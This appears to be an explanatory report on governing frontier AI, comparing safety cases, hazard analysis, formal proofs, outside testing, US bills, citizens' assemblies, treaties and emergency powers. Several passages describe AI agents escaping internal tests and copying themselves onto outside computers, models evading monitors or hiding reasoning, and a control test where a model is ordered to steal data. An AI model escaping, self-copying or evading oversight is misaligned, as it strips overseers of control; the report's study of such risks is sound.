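Because testing alone cannot show that an AI system is safe, many researchers have turned to safety cases like those of British nuclear operators. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the circumstances in which they hold. A developer might argue that a model cannot do anything very dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not use its dangerous abilities to cause a catastrophe.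 Developers lose the first argument as models improve, and the last depends heavily on alignment.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out several such arguments. One, sketched in 2025, concerned an AI agent working inside the company that made it. A team would make a model try to steal secret data and see whether the company's monitoring caught it, so the argument didn't have to assume that the agent was trustworthy. This largely avoids the problem of models that recognise tests, since the team orders the model to misbehave. But the argument works only if the team's attacks are at least as good as anything the real agent could devise, which becomes harder to believe as models get better at evading monitors.

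Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that most are started after the model is finished and rest on testers having found nothing seriously wrong with it. Aircraft safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout development as well as on successful test flights. An AI developer that followed this example would start its safety case before training, and might decide against a training method that made the model's reasoning harder to read.

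They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry that writing safety cases harms how people think, and he would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk. Both may be right, because a company that wants to release a model can easily produce a bad safety case even if the method is good.

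Bloomfield and Rushby would make that harder by requiring the authors to record every serious doubt and either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also suggest writing a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. This would be especially useful for AI, where people inside the same company disagree about the danger. But the authors can't answer a doubt that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues therefore question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast, and fear that these cases could create a false sense of safety.

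### Finding hazards and estimating their size

Some older methods for finding hazards suit AI better than failure rates do. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, attributes accidents to failures of control instead of broken parts. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information the controller gets back. They then ask what would happen if each control action were missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon or too late.

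This would have been a sensible way to examine OpenAI's internal tests in 2026, when engineers saw signs of the agents' escape about two months before they understood what the signs meant. An analyst who asked what would happen if a shutdown came that late might have found the weakness without knowing how the agents would escape.

In 2025 the researcher Simon Mylius applied STPA to the UK institute's sketch of an agent working inside a company. The analysis identified causes of failure that less systematic methods might miss, and Mylius recommended STPA as a check on existing tests and thresholds. This shows that STPA can be used on AI, but a single analysis of an imaginary system doesn't show how many hazards STPA would miss.

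Other researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to combine the probabilities of many small failures. In a version that Ziosi and colleagues describe, analysts split a cyberattack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and use a model's test scores to estimate how much the model would help attackers. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly damage is $50 million. If AI lets each group attempt 20 attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $160 million.

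Researchers have built nine such models of cyber risk. The models are useful because critics can dispute a particular number, such as the 8%, instead of arguing about the danger as a whole. Their weak point is estimating a criminal's success rate from a test score, which relies largely on expert judgement. There are hardly any past events from which to estimate the numbers for a loss of control over AI, so the method would mostly restate the experts' disagreement in numbers.

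Industry's safety methods therefore partly work for AI. They can help developers find hazards, expose weak arguments and compare some kinds of misuse, but they cannot currently show that a frontier model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a thousand, let alone one in a million.

### What mathematical proof can settle

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Such work used to be so slow that verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, took 20 person-years. Nobody has to trust Claude to accept the proofs, because a separate program checks each step.

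But each proof establishes only a property that could be stated precisely. One shows, for example, that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. The rule "never reads memory that belongs to another program" has an exact meaning, but "never helps anyone make a weapon" does not, because the same chemistry question might come from a student or a terrorist.

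Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for experimental networks of about 300 artificial neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The inputs were a few distances, angles and speeds, so the researchers could say exactly which advice would be wrong. A frontier model is vastly larger and accepts almost any text. A proof that the software running it has no bugs would show that the computer does the model's arithmetic correctly, not that its answers are safe.

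Proofs can still make the system around a model safer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend putting an AI system behind a "guard", a simpler program that checks its actions and that engineers can verify thoroughly. If a model controls a chemical plant, the guard could refuse any command that would raise the pressure above a fixed level, whatever reasons the model gave. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think engineers should aim for the safe use of AI rather than for "safe AI". A guard works where someone can define the dangerous actions in advance, so it helps much less with an assistant that writes code or advice for millions of people.

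Another approach is to make a danger impossible from the start. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That is a stronger argument for its safety than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. An AI developer could remove dangerous biology from the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that such filtering can reliably prevent models from learning complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. It also would not help with a skill like hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

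### Approval by someone else

Independent approval is the standard that applies best to AI, because it doesn't require knowing a model's failure rate or having a complete theory of how the model works. Frances Kelsey could block thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects. The reason for giving a regulator this power also applies to AI, since a developer that judges its own evidence profits from a favourable verdict.

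Outside testers already find problems that developers have missed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, describes one in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tested versions of the model with some or all of the biological safeguards switched off. An early version without its outer filters rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the tests found a weakness behind the outer filters before those filters failed.

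SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. By comparison, the FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX. A short review may be enough for a model that differs little from its predecessor, but SecureBio tested only one kind of danger, and its role was to advise OpenAI, not to approve the release.

Outside testing is not always independent either. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what it would examine, and could sometimes stop it from publishing bad results. They list possible remedies, including public funding, a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish. Testers also need to see more than a model's answers, because studies suggest that tests based on answers alone miss some risks. But giving many outsiders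 deep access makes the model easier to steal.

An approval system modelled on aviation, like the one Amodei has proposed, would also need enough qualified staff. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI. It found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment. An approver that lacks expertise may end up relying on the developer, as the FAA relied on Boeing.

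Regulators would have to change aviation's approach in two ways. They could not approve every possible use of a general-purpose AI model, so one body might examine it for catastrophic dangers and leave specific uses to other regulators, such as hospital use to medical regulators. They would also need to act before a company releases the model. A research reactor needs a licence before anyone switches it on, even though it produces no electricity for sale, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that the most capable AI models should need a licence before the company's own staff use them widely.

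### When nobody can meet the standard

A developer might reasonably object to some safety standards because nobody can meet them. If regulators required three billion hours of testing for every new version, a perfectly safe model would fail along with a dangerous one, and regulators couldn't use the result to tell them apart. IEC 61508 avoids this problem for ordinary software by prescribing development methods instead.

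But a flaw in the standard does not make the model safe. Before 1985 blood banks had no test for HIV, so they could not show that a unit of blood was free of it. The missing test was no reason to assume the blood was clean, and thousands of patients caught the virus from transfusions. A doctor could still justify giving blood to someone who was bleeding to death, but could hardly justify giving it to a patient who could safely do without it.

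Engineers have often responded by relying less on the part whose reliability they cannot prove. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a computerised system to shut it down in an emergency, and a second system that uses no software. The operator therefore did not have to show that the software would almost never fail. An AI developer can do something similar by limiting what a model can access, requiring a person to approve important actions, and starting with uses in which mistakes are easy to reverse. The developer then only has to show that a failure would do limited harm, which is much easier than showing that the model will not fail.

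Developers cannot limit the consequences of a failure in every deployment. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that can attack well-defended systems, the developer no longer controls any of the safeguards around the model. A company that lets a model run much of its AI research may also be unable to limit the consequences, because the model helps to design its successors. If a failure in such a deployment could be catastrophic and the developer cannot show that it is sufficiently unlikely, that is a reason against deploying the model, not a reason to reject the standard.

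Society can accept more risk in experiments whose dangers fall on volunteers, so early aviation is not a clear counterexample. The Wright brothers could not have met any modern safety standard, and the world is better off because they flew, but they mostly risked their own lives.

The benefits of an AI model might occasionally be large enough to justify releasing it without the usual evidence. In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorise a medicine that it has not yet approved if the likely benefits outweigh the known risks. The manufacturer can ask for this exception, but the FDA decides whether to grant it.

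## Who else could decide, and how well would each procedure work?

The FDA can make exceptions for urgently needed medicines because Congress first gave it the power to refuse approval. No public body has a settled power of this kind over frontier models, though many proposals would create one. Five things matter about anyone who might decide in the developer's place: whom they represent, whether they can refuse, what they know, how fast they can act, and who could turn them to serve a private interest.

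### A named person inside the company

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with changes that one company could make alone. A developer would record every consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo it. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the person who decided but not the objectors, so a junior engineer could object without hurting their chances of promotion.

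The company would also say who can stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already running. It would have to show that somebody has used this power or tested it in front of outsiders, or admit that nobody has. An untested power may fail when someone needs it, for instance because nobody on the night shift knows how to shut the agents down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a July bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, though someone would still have to decide to use that ability.

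Insiders know the most and can act fastest. But a named executive represents nobody outside the company and answers to people who may want the release. Naming the person who decides can also make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. The group wants reviewers to judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time, not how it turned out. Three of its four members work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

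They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. After two years the company would have built eight models and the team would have reviewed five. The team would finish reviewing the eighth model 11 months after the company built it. From these figures, outsiders could see when the company was building on models that nobody had finished checking. The figures alone would not prove that the company was going too fast, because a second review team might solve the problem.

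### Outside evaluators

The employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators would do much to solve the problem of knowledge. Anthropic compared its plan to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things the plan leaves out: the bank cannot stop their pay, they have set steps for moving from a question to an order, and they can act, for example by freezing a product. An evaluator without these powers can report that a model is dangerous but cannot stop the company from releasing it.

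Under their alternative, all the developers would pay into a common fund for supervisors. A person whom the company could not dismiss would be able to halt three kinds of action:

- training a model with more than a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment

Companies could create this power by contract before any law did. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed the examination. The power would take effect only once enough companies had joined, to protect the first to sign.

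A company that faced the loss of years of work could still leave the agreement, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law must eventually follow. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also wants Congress to require independent monitors at every company. But supervisors must be willing to use their powers. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. AI supervisors might be even more reluctant, because many would have worked for the companies they supervised.

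### An aviation regulator for AI

Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's deployment after it has been tested. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

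Private testers might have skills that the government finds hard to hire for. But developers who could choose among them would have a reason to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Government inspections would prevent this only if the inspectors could recognise a weak test.

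Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's own experience shows the need for this, because the government that would gain the power to block Claude blacklisted the company after a contract dispute. Limiting the power to four named dangers and letting courts review each refusal would make the power harder to misuse, though a court case could easily outlast the model's commercial life. Lawmakers would also have to say whether "deployment" includes a developer's own use of its model. If internal use didn't count, the agents that escaped from OpenAI's internal tests would have been outside the regulator's authority.

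### What the US government has now

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order under which developers can give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order does not let the government approve or block a launch.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, added promises about internal controls and outside audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

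On 3 December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker commitment that each company "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board review compliance by that date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

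The Accord's advantage is speed, since it gives the companies weeks to do what a law might take years to require. Auditors may also find problems that staff have missed or played down. But each company hires its own auditor, its own directors review the results, and its executives can still release the model.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them with existing arrangements.

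| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | None |
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies, voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill, not law | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December, not law | The developer would need approval before release |
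| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | The Commerce Secretary could block a model, or halt one in an emergency |

All three proposals therefore contain a real veto. They seem to differ in what happens if officials do nothing, perhaps for lack of staff. The developer would have to wait under MONITOR, but the release would presumably go ahead under FRONTIER, which sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would also give the government's existing influence over releases a legal basis, and developers and the public can challenge a published rule more easily than a private request.

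Of the three bills, SAFE AI would involve the government most in a developer's internal work. Government evaluators would work inside the company and test models before both internal and external deployment. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to oversee automated AI research. The other two bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

The weakness of SAFE AI is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI finished three flagship models between early September and mid-November 2026, and at that pace it would finish more than a dozen others before then. In the meantime, the main protection would be the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders, which would be available almost at once. These orders are for "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI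 Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But the secretary works for the president, who could discourage an order against a friendly company or demand one against a critic.

None of the proposals is close to passing. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September, according to Duball. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, but they would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. The July version of FRONTIER had several Republican sponsors, including its lead author, Jay Obernolte, who has not joined the revised bill.

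### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly to give people in every country a voice. Ordinary people chosen by lottery would question experts, discuss what they heard and reach a recommendation. If an assembly of 100 matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States.

A random assembly of 100 people can represent billions fairly well unless opinion is closely divided. If 60% of people would oppose a release after studying it, the assembly would have about a 2% chance of approving it by majority vote. If only 52% would oppose it, the chance would be about 31%. In practice, most people invited decline, so organisers have to correct for differences between those who accept and everyone else.

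Citizens' assemblies have a fairly good record of deliberating but a poor record of influencing governments. In 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens recommended legalising abortion, which many politicians thought too liberal for the country. The following year, 66% of voters agreed to repeal the constitutional ban. When political scientists gathered about 520 American voters for a weekend in 2019, Democrats and Republicans moved much closer together on the most divisive proposals. In France, however, President Macron promised to put forward a 150-member climate convention's proposals unfiltered, then weakened or dropped many of them. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. A global assembly on climate in 2021 had little visible effect on the UN negotiations it was meant to influence.

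An assembly would also be too slow to judge every new model, because even a quick one can take months. In Taiwan in 2024, while Tang was digital minister, 447 citizens discussed fraudulent online advertisements, and the legislature passed a law within four months. Members would also depend heavily on whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing papers, so a developer that wanted to capture an assembly would first try to influence those people.

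An assembly is better suited to setting a general rule than to approving particular models. Its members have no special ability to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning, but they can say what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for better medicine. A regulator could then apply their answer to each model. This would be fairer than a vote among the companies able to build the models.

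### The October 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. In a survey the institute published at about the same time, 64% of American adults said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe or that nobody should ever develop it.

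The statement applies before anyone builds the system, when people can still refuse, and it puts the burden of proof on developers. But it leaves open who would decide whether its two conditions had been met. If consensus means that almost every expert agrees, a few who expect disaster could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If a simple majority is enough, the ban could end while thousands of researchers still thought extinction quite likely. Public support is just as hard to define, since people polled after two minutes' thought may answer differently from an assembly that has studied the question for weeks.

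The statement therefore sets conditions but no procedure for applying them. It also covers only superintelligence, so it offers little guidance on today's frontier models, unless someone thinks one of them could build superintelligence by itself. A ban in one country would not bind developers in another.

### Agreements between states

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, so the compact could represent far more people than an American law. But it is still a proposal, and none of its four subjects amounts to a power to stop a release.

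Some people want an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders suggested one for superintelligence in 2023. The IAEA's inspectors know a good deal about what they inspect, but they cannot shut down a weapons programme. If a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where a single veto can block action. The agency reported North Korea in 2003, which tested a bomb in 2006.

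The United States had proposed something much stronger in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. An AI agency with a real veto could fail for the same reason if the leading country wanted to keep its lead until everyone else had submitted to inspection.

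Amodei would begin with a coalition of democracies that coordinates regulation, shares advanced chips and restricts adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a pandemic started with the help of AI would spread beyond the coalition's borders. Inspectors also need to see what happens in countries the coalition distrusts, and people are more likely to accept rules they helped write. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024, partly because it no longer counts India as a democracy. Even a coalition that included India would leave out most of the people affected.

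Ryan would start a verification process in the UN General Assembly and give the most exposed countries a central role in setting testing standards. A body with broader membership than any single coalition would have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would be fairer but probably much slower. The IAEA began work 12 years after the first atomic bomb, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect 13 years after that. The treaty was also not very equal, because it recognised five countries as nuclear powers while the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

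Ryan concedes that inspection is difficult, since countries spent years negotiating checks for the treaty against biological weapons before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Large data centres are easier to find than a small biology laboratory, but a finished model fits on a few hard drives. A coalition might therefore be the quickest way to begin, but it would have a better claim to speak for others if it published its test results and gave non-member countries a say from the start.

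### When there is no time to ask

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have escaped from a test and are copying themselves onto other companies' computers. It can shut down its own machines without asking anyone. But to delete the other copies, it would have to break into systems it doesn't own. No assembly, legislature or international agency could decide within the hour whether it should.

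The developer could have asked others earlier, because people can foresee this kind of emergency even if they cannot predict when it will happen. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, suggests consulting people in advance about hypothetical situations, which need not reveal any secrets. Saunders thinks decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and should not use the risk of a leak as an excuse for asking nobody.

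With the answers, the developer could publish the conditions under which it would act. American stock exchanges similarly halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to choose a threshold during a panic. A developer might announce that if it confirmed that copies of its agents were on outside systems, it would warn the systems' owners and ask network providers to cut the connections. It should also say what would end the emergency.

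Saunders wants at least some of the people making the judgment to have no money or power at stake, and doubts that people who have spent years making a system safe can judge it critically. Courts keep judges on call at night for urgent warrants, and a developer could likewise keep outside experts on call. If three experts each had an independent 16% chance of approving a harmful step, the chance that at least two would approve it would be about 7%.

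The judges should approve the narrowest step that would work, and prefer a reversible one. Disconnecting a computer is better than deleting its files, and deleting a confirmed copy is better than disabling every machine that might hold one. Because hurried estimates are unreliable, the expected benefits should also clearly exceed the harms. Saunders thinks a ratio of 1.1 to 1 is too low and that 10 to 1 might be enough.

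After the developer acts, independent reviewers should see the evidence it had at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an emergency stop be short, that only an independent body be able to extend it, and that those affected have the right to a fast appeal.

### Can emergency powers be kept from growing?

Critics of emergency powers argue that people will use them when there is no emergency. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency decrees to restore public order, and presidents came to use it for ordinary economic policy. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, Hitler's government used the article to suspend civil liberties, by a decree that stayed in force until 1945. Democracies also find states of emergency hard to end. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 46 years later.

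AI companies would be tempted too, since they can nearly always point to a rival who is about to act. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's rules for dangerous models did not say whether the company would release a model at the most severe level of risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI then promised to reduce the risk before any such release, but its chief executive remained the main judge of whether it had done enough.

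A company that only occasionally abuses emergency powers could still abuse them more often than it uses them legitimately. Suppose it faces one real emergency and 50 occasions when the powers would merely be convenient. If it used them in the real emergency and on a tenth of the other occasions, five of its six uses would be abuses.

Limiting what a company may do when it declares an emergency is more practical than forbidding all emergency action, because someone facing a real catastrophe would probably act anyway, without published conditions, outside judges or a review. If the rules allow a company only to stop or contain its own system, customers might lose a few days of service if it abused them. The company would have much more to gain by inventing an emergency if the rules let it release a model early or disable a rival's data centre.

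Ancient Rome had two useful safeguards on emergency power. A consul normally appointed the dictator, so the dictator did not choose himself, and he had to step down within six months. In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested a modern version in which a legislature would need a 60% majority to renew emergency powers the first time, 70% the second and 80% the third. An AI company's emergency powers could similarly lapse after three days unless an outside body renewed them.

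The Roman limits worked for about three centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar had armies strong enough to ignore them. Emergency rules for AI should therefore never permit a pivotal act, because it could make a company just as hard to remove.
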